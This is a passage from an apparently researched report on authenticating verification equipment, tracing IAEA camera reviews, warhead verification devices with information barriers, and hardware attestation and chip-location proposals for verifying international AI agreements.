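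Authorisation also applies only to the version that the reviewers saw. Haddal and colleagues recommend another review after any modification, before the equipment goes into use. Tolk and colleagues are less strict about joint-use equipment, saying that a change could require a new review, depending on its size and complexity. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes need one, which is difficult with software because changing one line can disable a protection, while changing a thousand may only alter the layout of a menu.

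It is hard to measure how well the reviews work. People often ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the agency's equipment. Without adequate authentication and tamper indication, Tolk and Zendel write, "the only valid answer is 'I don't know'". Even with these measures, the agency can count only the attempts it detects. A long record with no known successful attack could mean that security is excellent, that hosts never tried, or that a few attacks went unnoticed.

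### A plan to grade the assessments

In 2001 the agency planned to make its assessments more uniform by using the *Common Criteria*, an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology. The standard is a large catalogue of requirements. Some concern what a product does, such as encrypting data. Others concern *assurance*, the reasons to believe the product does this properly, such as evidence that somebody has tested it or inspected its design.

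The standard groups its assurance requirements into seven levels, from EAL1 ("functionally tested") to EAL7 ("formally verified design and tested"). A higher level means that evaluators examined the product more rigorously, not necessarily that it has more protective features.

DeVaney, Hansen and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory examined the IAEA's draft in *A Review of the IAEA Vulnerability Assessment Level Scheme* (2001), which they wrote for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The laboratory wanted to know whether the United States could use a similar method for monitoring equipment in Russia. The IAEA had defined three vulnerability assessment levels of its own.

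| IAEA level | Name | Roughly equivalent to | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAL1 | Minimally acceptable assessment | EAL3, methodically tested and checked | Supporting equipment that holds no critical safeguards information |
| VAL2 | State-of-the-art assessment | EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Safeguards equipment in general |
| VAL3 | Critical equipment assessment | EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Small, critical, specialised equipment |

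The agency preferred VAL2 partly because of cost. Vendors were already aiming for EAL4 with many commercial products, so a developer could start with one of these and add whatever the agency required. VAL3 would have added a relatively large cost to an instrument's development, so the agency reserved it for small devices.

The draft contained 243 criteria, two of them new and 26 revised from the standard. Nearly a third, 77, covered how the developer designed the product, while 52 covered keeping up assurance after the assessment and only 12 covered finding vulnerabilities. These counts don't measure how much work each group involves, but the plan clearly relied heavily on evidence from the developer. A company that keeps its source code secret or goes out of business could be a problem for such a scheme even if its product is sound.

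DeVaney and colleagues suspected that the 52 criteria on later assurance were a placeholder. The Common Criteria's developers were unhappy with that part of the standard and planned to rewrite it. So the draft was weakest on what to do when equipment changes after approval. This problem became more important as instruments acquired software that the agency could update remotely.

An assessor's report would have described how well an instrument stood up to specified attacks, rather than passing or failing it, and the agency would have decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable. This is more accurate than a simple pass, because the same camera may be good enough for a store of natural uranium but too weak for a plutonium plant. However, the result depends on which attacks the agency thinks to specify, and detailed reports are harder to compare across instruments than grades.

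The agency had also not settled who would do the assessments. It had no programme for certifying assessors and generally relied on experts from member states. It hoped to use commercial laboratories working under an arrangement in which countries recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates. At the time, the arrangement had 14 members, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Israel, but not China, India, Iran or Russia. Many hosts would therefore have had to accept a certificate from a system they had no part in.

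Russia was taking steps to join, but DeVaney and colleagues saw a deeper difficulty. They wrote that Russian security evaluations aimed to guarantee that no risk remained, whereas Western evaluators tried to manage risks they could not remove. This is an American description, and Russian engineers might have described their practice differently. If it is accurate, the same VAL2 report could reassure one government and alarm another, because it describes weaknesses that remain.

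Later descriptions of the agency's practice suggest that the three levels never became routine. In 2008, Tolk and colleagues distinguished between a review by the agency's experts and an assessment by outsiders, but did not mention levels. The IAEA's 2011 handbook lists security services, such as confidentiality and access control, and names the Common Criteria as one of three sources for the list. Haddal and colleagues describe only one kind of vulnerability review. The agency may still have used the levels internally, but it appears to have adopted some of the standard's concepts without its grading system.

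### Attacks before the instrument reaches the plant

A vulnerability review examines a design, but an attacker can also interfere with the manufacture or delivery of individual devices. According to *Cybersecurity Assessment Methodology for International Safeguards* (2016), new features such as Bluetooth and satellite positioning had given attackers openings that earlier equipment lacked. The IAEA's published guidance on protecting nuclear plants and their computers did not specifically address safeguards equipment. The US Department of Energy therefore asked two of its laboratories, Sandia and Idaho, to spend a year studying such weaknesses and recommending remedies.

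Haddal and colleagues, also at Sandia, follow an instrument from the first list of requirements to its retirement. They point out that safeguards equipment differs from ordinary products in two ways. Most owners worry less about their equipment once it is in use, because they keep it in buildings they control, but the IAEA's instruments are used in a potential adversary's building. Few customers buy such instruments, so an attacker who sees an order can easily guess where it is going.

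They advise asking at the requirements stage which features the instrument must *not* have, which is similar to Brotz's test. It may be cheaper to use a standard component and switch off its Bluetooth in software, but software that can switch a feature off can probably switch it on again. Leaving out the Bluetooth hardware protects both the host and the agency, because neither has to trust a software setting.

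They suggest collecting the instrument from the manufacturer or having a trusted carrier deliver it. They list customs among the places where someone could intercept and alter a package, which is a good reason for the IAEA to ask states not to open its shipments. The OPCW's border check requires shipments to be opened, so it would be hard to design one procedure that satisfied both organisations.

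To check software on arrival, the agency needs the developer's hash. Haddal and colleagues advise getting the hash separately from the software, for example by post or telephone if the software was downloaded. Otherwise, an attacker who replaces the program on a website can also replace the hash published beside it. Haddal and colleagues also recommend keeping a printed record of the hashes and an offline copy of the software.

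The paper's advice to "use trusted manufacturer" is less helpful, because it would not have protected Crypto AG's customers. The paper also recommends vetting subcontractors and auditing factories, which might find more problems, but only if the auditors look at the right design. It describes generic risks and does not identify a flaw in any specific IAEA instrument, so it is not evidence that the agency's cameras are insecure.

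### The camera grows old

The NGSS camera shows how slow this process is. *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System* (Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi, 2016) dates its technology to about 2007 and its first field use to 2010. In 2011 the IAEA still described the system as in the final stages of development and testing, so the first cameras were presumably on trial. The IAEA planned to start replacing its old cameras in 2012 and finish by 2020. According to *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014), development took more than five years and involved other inspectorates, national support programmes and commercial suppliers. Independent third parties also carried out assessments as part of the purchase.

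By 2016, Finker and colleagues, all agency staff, expected the IAEA to need new cameras from 2025 because the existing technology would become obsolete. On this schedule, the last of the existing cameras would have been installed in plants in 2020, when their technology was about 13 years old and the first replacements were about five years away. The next system is supposed to work for at least ten years after installation, so a camera installed in 2026 would have to resist attackers until at least 2036.

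Cryptography can weaken in that time. Haddal and colleagues advise against using two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, and note that researchers had recently produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. They warn that equipment may lack the protection it needs five or ten years after it is approved.

Faster approval would give the agency newer cameras, but most of the delay comes from the development, field tests and reviews that give people reason to trust the camera. Software updates could also keep cameras current, but each one moves the camera further from the version that reviewers examined. A sensible compromise would be to design the cryptography as a separate part that the agency can replace and have reviewed separately. The host would then know which part had changed and could ask for evidence that the update had not changed the others.

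### Software that reads the pictures

If 1,400 cameras each took a picture every five minutes, they would produce about 400,000 pictures a day. Inspectors once reviewed film on special tables and later used videotape machines, some of which could detect changes in the scene. For the DCM 14 cameras, the agency introduced GARS, a program that runs on a personal computer.

Moeslinger, Smejkal and colleagues, in *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*, report that inspectors still devote considerable resources to reviewing pictures. Their review software, GARS, is more than two decades old and has become difficult to maintain and less suited to inspectors' current needs. Staff of the IAEA and the European Commission have worked together on a replacement, NGSR. If both inspectorates adopt it, they can share the cost of maintaining it, but any errors in the software would affect them both.

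Review software runs on the inspectorate's computers, where an operator can't easily reach it. But if the software misses the two pictures that show a fuel assembly leaving the pond, the valid signatures on those pictures don't help. The agency's authorisation procedure therefore covers software as well as equipment.

Machine learning makes this kind of approval harder. A program that compares two pictures and reports any difference above a fixed threshold is fairly easy to understand. A model trained on thousands of examples to recognize which changes matter could save inspectors far more time by ignoring a passing worker or a flickering lamp. But its rules are spread over many numbers, and reading them doesn't show what the model will miss.

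Spot checks would help little. Suppose the model sets aside 100,000 pictures as uninteresting, and two of them show a removal. An inspector who looks at 300 of these pictures at random has about a 0.6 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the two. A better test is to stage removals in front of a camera, in different light and with different equipment, and see how many the model finds. The agency would need to repeat the test whenever it retrained the model, and to keep some of the recordings from the developers so that nobody could tune the model to pass.

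## Devices that both sides must trust, from warhead verification, 1987 to 2026

Neither a list of approved equipment nor vetting by the inspectorate is enough when an instrument has to measure something secret, such as a nuclear warhead. If a state agrees to dismantle its warheads, inspectors need to know that each one is real, because the owner could dismantle a dummy and hide the weapon. But an instrument that can tell a warhead from a dummy usually also collects data about the weapon's construction. In 1989 the Soviet Union let American scientists measure the gamma rays from one of its weapons. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), the resulting publications are probably still the most precise public source on how a real warhead is built.

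OPCW inspectors stay with their equipment while the host examines it. The IAEA seals its devices, and only its own staff maintain the parts that matter for security. Neither method works for a device that has measured a warhead, because the device may contain secrets and the host will not let inspectors open it or take it home.

### Both sides want the last look

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes the conflict between host certification and equipment authentication. Each side will insist on being the last to inspect the device in private. If the inspectors bring it, the host's experts want to open it and look for a hidden memory or transmitter. The inspectors then want to open it again, in case those experts changed something. The host then has to inspect it again, and this continues until one side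 stops and trusts that the other hasn't tampered with the device.

MacArthur and colleagues note that the host needs total confidence that no secrets will escape, while the inspectors need only "appropriate" confidence in the result. They expect two restraints to offset this imbalance. Either side can veto the design, and a host that exploits its position will be the inspector on the next visit. The second restraint does not apply when the inspectors come from the IAEA, which has no warheads to inspect.

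### Two-party rules for simple instruments

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles and set up a Special Verification Commission, which either side could convene. The commission's tasks included setting out the characteristics and use of inspection equipment, according to *Trust & Verify* (2018), the magazine of VERTIC, a verification research group in London. The two sides could settle technical details there without reopening the treaty, and neither could outvote the other.

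The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2016, the United States called the Commission's first meeting in 13 years, over a Russian missile that it said broke the treaty. That meeting and another in 2017 made little progress. The Commission gave both sides equal standing, but it could settle little once they no longer wanted to agree.

*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules for handling inspection equipment under New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia. Inspectors had to send their equipment to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly take it apart during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and stored it between uses. Inspectors then checked mainly that the detector responded to a radioactive test source, and did little to look for software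 tampering.

These rules were adequate because the instrument only counted neutrons, mostly to confirm that an object was *not* nuclear. The count revealed very little, so the host had little information to protect. New START, which expired in February 2026, never required anyone to measure a warhead in detail.

### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the IAEA, Russia and the United States worked on the harder task of placing plutonium and highly enriched uranium from the two states' weapons programmes under permanent IAEA monitoring. Some of this material was in pieces whose shape and composition were still secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the two states to help others make nuclear weapons, so they could not let IAEA inspectors learn those secrets.

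Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project throughout, describes the options the parties considered in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The most ambitious was to follow warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. The parties chose the more modest aim of verifying that a container held weapons material, without trying to establish that the material came from a warhead.

The parties to the Trilateral Initiative reviewed every measurement method they could think of, starting with those the IAEA already used. According to Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001), all of them could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. The parties therefore agreed to put the instruments behind an *information barrier*, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that hides the measurements and shows only whether an object passes agreed tests. The OPCW's blinded chemical analyser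 works on the same principle, but it can also show which chemical it has found.

### Three lights

The main instrument became known as the AVNG. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) gives its specifications and has authors from all three parties. An operator places a closed container in a shielded enclosure. One detector measures the energies of the gamma rays, which differ between isotopes, and another counts neutrons. Software combines the two measurements to estimate the mass of plutonium.

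The version that Russia later built had a light for each of three questions, according to *Testing the AVNG*:

- Is there plutonium in the container?
- Is there less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, as in weapons material?
- Is there more than 2 kilograms of plutonium?

A container with 6 kilograms of weapons plutonium would show the same three green lights as one with 2.1 kilograms. An owner could therefore remove 3.9 kilograms from the first container before the measurement and still pass. A higher threshold would make this harder but would reveal more about the contents.

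The specifications also covered how the system handles the hidden data. The computers have no hard drives. Their programs are stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, and measurements are held in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If anyone opens the system during a secret measurement, a separate "security watchdog" cuts the power.

The AVNG also had an open mode, in which inspectors could measure plutonium that was not secret and see all the data. This gave them some evidence that the lights were right, but a rigged machine might work properly only in open mode. The designers addressed this by using two computers, as Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features*. One does the measuring. The other controls the displays and receives the signal that the container is secret. Data can pass only from the first to the second, so the measuring computer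 gets no signal that could make it behave differently.

The design was clever, but the test pieces could not truly represent the secret ones, so a program written to cheat might recognise the test pieces from their measurements.

### What the demonstrations showed

American engineers showed a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. They showed a second the following summer, outside the Initiative. At the second demonstration, according to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, visiting Russians chose a sample for remeasurement, saw the watchdog shut the system down and examined the equipment up close.

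Both prototypes had intermittent faults that occurred only in secure mode, when nobody could see diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggested a display that would show error codes only to the host. That would help with repairs but would also give the host information that the inspectors lacked.

Russia's version was ready for a demonstration in June 2009, seven years after the Initiative had ended. The machine was in a secure area at Sarov, a Russian weapons laboratory, and the American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site. They followed the measurements by telephone each morning and watched a video of them in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators by phone to smile and wave at the camera, and gave them unpredictable objects to show on camera, such as an airline baggage tag. The observers also chose which test piece to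 measure next.

These precautions were good evidence that the observers were seeing that day's measurements and that the machine gave correct answers for plutonium of known composition, but they could not rule out a hidden function that only a secret item would trigger. Thron and colleagues accept that authenticating such a system will generally not produce absolute confidence, and they recommend many layers of evidence.

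### A success with an unsolved problem

By November 2001, Russia and the United States were close to approving a model agreement, but the new governments in both countries were less interested, and the parties closed the project in 2002. Shea later wrote that the two administrations had decided to "call it a success, and walk away". No state went on to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA to use the system.

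The project's final report stated that the working group had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. This seems too optimistic. In 2001 Shea had called authentication the agency's most challenging task, because each instrument would have to be made and certified in the country where inspectors would use it. Brotz's rule of last sole control would require inspectors to treat such an instrument as the host's. Shea still listed authentication among the unresolved issues at a 2014 seminar, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014).

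The Initiative made more progress on protecting the host's secrets than on convincing the inspectors. It ended for political reasons, but a more favourable government would still have had to deal with authentication.

### How to share the last look

MacArthur and colleagues use several copies of the device to avoid the argument over who gets the last private inspection. The host gets it for the copy that measures the warhead, and the inspectors take a different copy home.

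| Step | What happens | Who gains confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both sides develop the device together | Both |
| 2 | The host certifies several copies | Host |
| 3 | The inspectors pick one copy at random for use, and at least one more to take home | Inspectors |
| 4 | The inspectors examine the second copy in their own laboratory | Inspectors |
| 5 | Both sides test the first copy at the host's site | Inspectors |
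| 6 | Both sides use the first copy for the inspection | |

The two sides store any remaining copies under joint seal as spares. The copy that the inspectors take home has never measured anything secret, so the host can let it leave, and the inspectors can take as long as they like to dismantle it.

Joint development means neither side may include a "black box", a part that the other does not fully understand. MacArthur and colleagues also want documents detailed enough for an independent party to build the same system. Publishing the circuit diagrams would let states outside the agreement check the design too. The AVNG project tried only part of this, because the two sides wrote the specifications together but Russia designed and built the system itself.

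Random selection moves the authentication problem to another time and place without solving it, according to MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*. The copies must stay identical after the inspectors choose them, so somebody has to keep track of both the copy in the host's building and the one the inspectors take home. The paper suggests building large instruments from modules, such as a neutron counter made of six slabs, so that inspectors can take home a single slab. However, people may lose track of modules that are too small.

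### One altered copy in ten

The same method can protect the host from the inspectors. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the inspectors supply *n* copies, the host takes apart all but two, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably.

If the inspectors alter one of ten copies and the host examines eight, the host has an 80 per cent chance of catching the altered one. In general, examining *k* of *n* copies catches a single altered copy with probability *k*/*n*.

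If the inspectors altered two copies, both escape examination only if they are the two left over. There are 45 ways to choose two copies from ten, so the chance of this is 1 in 45, or about 2 per cent. If the inspectors altered three or more, the host is certain to examine at least one of them.

Kowitt and colleagues give the chance of an undetected substitution as 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)]. That is correct for two altered copies, but a single altered copy goes undetected with probability 2/*n*, which is nine times as high when *n* is ten. One altered copy may be enough to leak a secret. To reduce the risk to 1 per cent, the inspectors would need to supply 15 copies according to the published formula, but 200 if only one copy is altered.

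All these figures assume that examining an altered copy always reveals the alteration. If the host's experts notice it only half the time, a single altered copy among ten has a 60 per cent chance of going undetected. If every copy contains the same hidden function in a chip that nobody can examine fully, buying more copies doesn't help.

### Parts that nobody can check by eye

An inspector can compare a simple circuit with its diagram by looking at it or taking an X-ray. Brotz explains that this does not work for processors and other programmable parts, because two chips can look identical and run different programs. The inspector therefore has to check the program as well as the chip.

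Brotz proposes checking every stage of development against the one before. The parties first agree on a complete list of functions. They check the source code (the program as people write it) against that list, and then check the compiled version, which the machine runs, against the source code. Once they trust the compiled version, it can serve as the golden copy for every device.

Checking a device against the golden copy is easy. The earlier comparisons are harder because there is no identical file to compare with, and the same source code can produce different programs depending on the compiler. Examiners have to work out what each version does and whether it does anything extra. Brotz writes that in many cases the tools for this are still being researched or do not exist. He suggests testing the tools on designs with deliberate changes, to see how many of the changes they find.

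Even a perfect check of the program can miss tampering elsewhere in the system. Vavrek and colleagues point out that a hash of the analysis code won't reveal a changed setting elsewhere in the computer that makes the code load a different software library. They propose testing the whole instrument at once. Before handing it over, inspectors run it with a secret series of random settings and record the results. When they get it back, they repeat the series and compare the two sets of results. Radioactive decay is random, so the results never match exactly, and the inspectors have to decide how large a difference should raise an alarm.

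In a laboratory trial with a gamma-ray detector, this method detected two kinds of tampering. It requires a clean instrument at the start, so it can reveal changes made by the host but not a function that was already there. It also works only if the host cannot undo its changes before the second test. Vavrek and colleagues mention two exercises, LETTERPRESS in 2020 and the Data Authentication Demonstration in 2022, but still call authentication "an open problem".

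### Doing without software

Some researchers have tried to make the electronics simpler instead. One proposal uses computers from the 1980s, whose larger components are easier to examine. Kowitt and colleagues object that somebody still has to authenticate the programs these machines run. Their own prototype, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, has no software. It uses about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, most of them cheap and widely available. They have published the full circuit design.

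The device compares an object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from a deployed missile. A generator fires pulses of neutrons at the object, and slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector behind it. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of one particular energy, and those that get through arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds, and separately those that arrive between 95 and 105, where uranium has little effect. It blocks everything else. Inspectors see only the two totals, in binary, on a row of lights.

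If the object contains less uranium-235 than the reference, more neutrons get through in the first period. In the trial, the ratio of the two count rates was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Because the ratio itself might reveal something, the host can put a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in front of both objects. The foil affects both measurements equally, so inspectors can compare the objects without learning what either contains.

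Raw detector signals, the most sensitive data in the circuit, pass through only 15 of its parts. A host could realistically examine all 15, but nobody can examine every transistor in a chip that contains millions. The design is less flexible, though, because changing what the device can measure means altering the circuit by hand.

The prototype is far from ready for use under a treaty. The team tested it on flat plates, which are much simpler in shape than a warhead's components, and has not yet tested it against a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The neutron generator was unstable, so the main result uses data from only the two days when it was stable. Kowitt and colleagues do not address how to authenticate the detector, the cables or the generator, and acknowledge that someone could substitute a part at the factory or during shipping. They leave the rules on where parts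 come from to treaty negotiators. No state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of another's warheads under an arms control agreement, so negotiators have not had to write such rules.

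## AI verification devices and what would have to be certified, 2023 to 2026

An advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, so it is far too complex to examine part by part, unlike the software-free warhead detector. Most proposals for verifying international agreements on AI still rely on such chips or on devices attached to them.

Two states might agree not to train any AI model with more than a certain amount of computing, or to test their largest models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. A satellite can find a data centre, but it can't show whether the machines inside are training a model, running a finished one or forecasting the weather. Code and data are also easy to copy and hide. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concentrates on chips because they are physical objects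 that inspectors can count, and because only a few companies make the best ones. Inspectors can't check these chips by eye, though, because there are millions of them and looking at a rack doesn't show what program it is running.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, divide the job into four tasks. The inspectorate has to check that:

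- the host produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims
- those models, data and code comply with the rules
- known data centres are doing no large undeclared work
- no data centres are hidden

They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which leaves smaller users alone.

### How a chip vouches for its software

Hardware attestation is meant to help with the first three tasks. It begins at the factory, where the maker puts a private key into the chip and signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.

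When the chip starts up, a small built-in program computes a hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and the chip combines the hashes into one value, called a *measurement*. The inspectorate sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the measurement together with that number. The inspectorate checks the certificate and the signature, and compares the measurement with a reference value for the approved software.

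The toy keys from the camera example can show how this works. The private key is 7, the public key is 3, and every result is the remainder after division by 33. The chip starts with the value 0. For each program, it doubles the current value and adds the program's hash. If the three start-up programs have the hashes 4, 9 and 20, the value goes from 0 to 4, then 17, then 21. The inspectorate sends the number 6, which the chip adds to get 27. The chip signs this by computing 27⁷, which leaves a remainder of 3. The inspectorate cubes the 3 to recover 27, then subtracts 6 to get 21, the expected value.

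If someone had altered the second program so that its hash was 10, the final value would have been 23. If the host resends the old signature the next day, when the random number is 11, the inspectorate gets 16 and rejects it.

| Step | What the inspectorate has to trust |
|---|---|
| The maker puts a key in the chip | Nobody kept a copy, and nobody can read the key out of the chip |
| The maker certifies the key | The maker has not certified counterfeits |
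| The chip measures its start-up | The first program is honest, since no earlier program measures it |
| The chip signs the report | The circuit signs only true measurements |
| The inspectorate checks the report | The reference value belongs to harmless software, and the checking program works |

A related feature, *secure boot*, blocks system software that hasn't been signed by an approved party, normally the chip's maker. This may suit a bank renting computers, but in an agreement between the United States and China, the maker could be a company from the other side. Baker and colleagues suggest transferring this authority from the maker to the inspectorate. The two sides could also work out the reference values together by simulating a correct start-up, instead of accepting the maker's figures.

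*Confidential computing* extends attestation to a program that works on secret data. The host supplies an encrypted model and the inspectorate supplies encrypted tests. Both can read the program beforehand, and the hardware is supposed to let only that program decrypt the data. The hardware then signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. Nvidia's recent AI chips have the feature, and Baker and colleagues list other designers that have built or announced versions, including Huawei, Google and Graphcore.

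### What a valid report leaves unproved

A chip's report describes its state only at the moment it started up or answered a query, and the host might load different software afterwards. To detect this, the inspectorate could query the chip every few seconds, or the chip could contain a counter that records any time spent running unapproved software. But Harack and colleagues point out that AI chips often break down, so a chip's failure to respond isn't good evidence of tampering.

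If each chip issues a signed certificate for every job it runs, the host could also withhold reports by deleting the certificates for forbidden jobs. To detect this, chips could keep a tamper-proof count of the certificates they have issued, or the inspectorate could compare the computing time recorded in the certificates with the time available. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its certificates account for 6.5 million, the missing 700,000 would be enough to run about 970 chips all month. Idle or broken chips might explain the gap, so the inspectorate would need other evidence before accusing the host.

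Attestation covers only chips that the inspectorate knows about. To find other chips, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory to their destruction, or rely on intelligence and whistleblowers. Even in a declared data centre, a host could connect an altered chip to genuine ones and pass data through it unrecorded. Baker and colleagues suggest preventing this by having chips check each other's certificates.

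The hardest question is what a computation is for, because a measurement can identify a program without showing what someone intends to do with the result. A host might disguise the weights of a forbidden model (the numbers that training produces) as ordinary output, or label training data as something else. Baker and colleagues propose having the system software look for signs of this, such as how data move between chips, but they list the problem among those that still need research. A host can also train a dangerous model efficiently enough to stay within a limit on computing, and no device can fix that flaw in the rule.

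### A chip that nobody can open

An inspectorate that doubts the chip itself has few ways to check it. Harack and colleagues know of no method for examining an entire advanced chip without destroying it. Laboratories can strip off one layer at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope, but this destroys the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two such chips are identical. Random selection, which is used in warhead verification, is therefore weaker for chips, because a clean sample does not show that the chip left in the data centre is clean.

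Random sampling helps if cheating requires many altered chips, but it offers little protection if a single altered chip is enough to break into a whole cluster. If one chip in 1,000 is altered, destroying 100 to inspect them gives about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one. A 95 per cent chance requires destroying about 3,000. Those chips alone would cost $90 million at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100, and the laboratory would still have to recognise the alteration.

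The security record of commercial chips is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite several cases in which researchers with small budgets defeated leading companies' protections. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Finding flaws can improve security, since companies can repair some of them, and iPhones have become much harder to break into than a decade ago. But hardware flaws usually last for the life of the chip.

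Researchers with physical access to machines have broken attestation on commercial processors, for example in the TEE.fail attack of October 2025. Intel and AMD responded that these features are not designed to stop physical attacks. According to Harack and colleagues, Nvidia also did not intend the confidential computing on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to resist sophisticated physical attacks.

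This is a reasonable limit for a product sold to cloud customers, who mostly fear hackers and rely on the data centre to keep intruders out. Under an AI agreement, the data centre's owner is the suspect, as the plant's operator is for the IAEA. Existing chips might be good enough if inspectors and cameras monitored them closely, but the cameras would then need approval too.

Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. This figure only illustrates the scale of the cost, since an agreement might cover fewer chips, or states might wait for the old ones to wear out.

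### Beijing's questions to Nvidia

The host's fear of hidden functions led to a public dispute in 2025. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips and that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

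Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches or spyware either, and that building in such features would help hackers.

The regulator's announcement contained no technical evidence, and a company's denial cannot prove that a chip has no hidden function. Attestation would not have settled the matter, because a valid report would have shown only that the H20 was genuine and running Nvidia's software, and Beijing suspected Nvidia itself. China's technical question was fair, and Crypto AG's customers would have had good reason to ask it, though China might also have had commercial or diplomatic motives for raising the issue.

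### Washington's bills to locate chips

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, the American proposal behind part of this dispute, in May 2025 to prevent chip smuggling to China. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a popular way to locate a chip combines attestation with the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Because the signals can't travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

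Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 5 milliseconds after the request comes from a chip no more than about 500 kilometres away. If the chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur but is in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, a server in Kuala Lumpur will wait at least 25 milliseconds for a reply through fibre. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem much closer. However, the method depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who copied it could leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China.

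Researchers have demonstrated the method with H100s. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in December 2025, can do part of the same job. It lets customers monitor their chips in different data centres. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, Nvidia confirmed that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

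In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a summary from the House committee on China, which says the bill requires the Commerce Department to implement location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not force companies to install tracking technology or remote shut-off, and that the department could waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness. Both accounts can be right if companies must establish where their chips are but can choose how. Infobae lists site inspections and sworn statements as acceptable alternatives to signals from the chip.

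The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested and potentially infeasible" (translated from Infobae's Spanish). Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply but had never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, concluded in September 2026 that signals from the chip were also the cheapest option.

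By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include all three in the final defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

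The Chip Security Act would let the American government learn where a chip is but not what it is computing, and the bill does not provide for disabling smuggled chips. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify their operating licence before connecting.

These are export controls, imposed by one state on chips that others buy. A foreign host has no agreed right to examine the tracking software or receive a copy of the data it sends. The technology could also serve an agreement between states, but a government that first encounters it as an American anti-smuggling measure may find it hard to accept later as a neutral inspection tool. Harack and colleagues also warn that armed forces will not want a rival to know exactly where their chips are.

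### Watching the chips from outside

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these difficulties. Engineers could design them for security instead of speed, add them to existing data centres and build them from older, simpler chips. Laboratories can reliably photograph the circuits of some single-layer chips. The two sides could also make the devices together in a factory that doesn't hold the industry's most valuable secrets.

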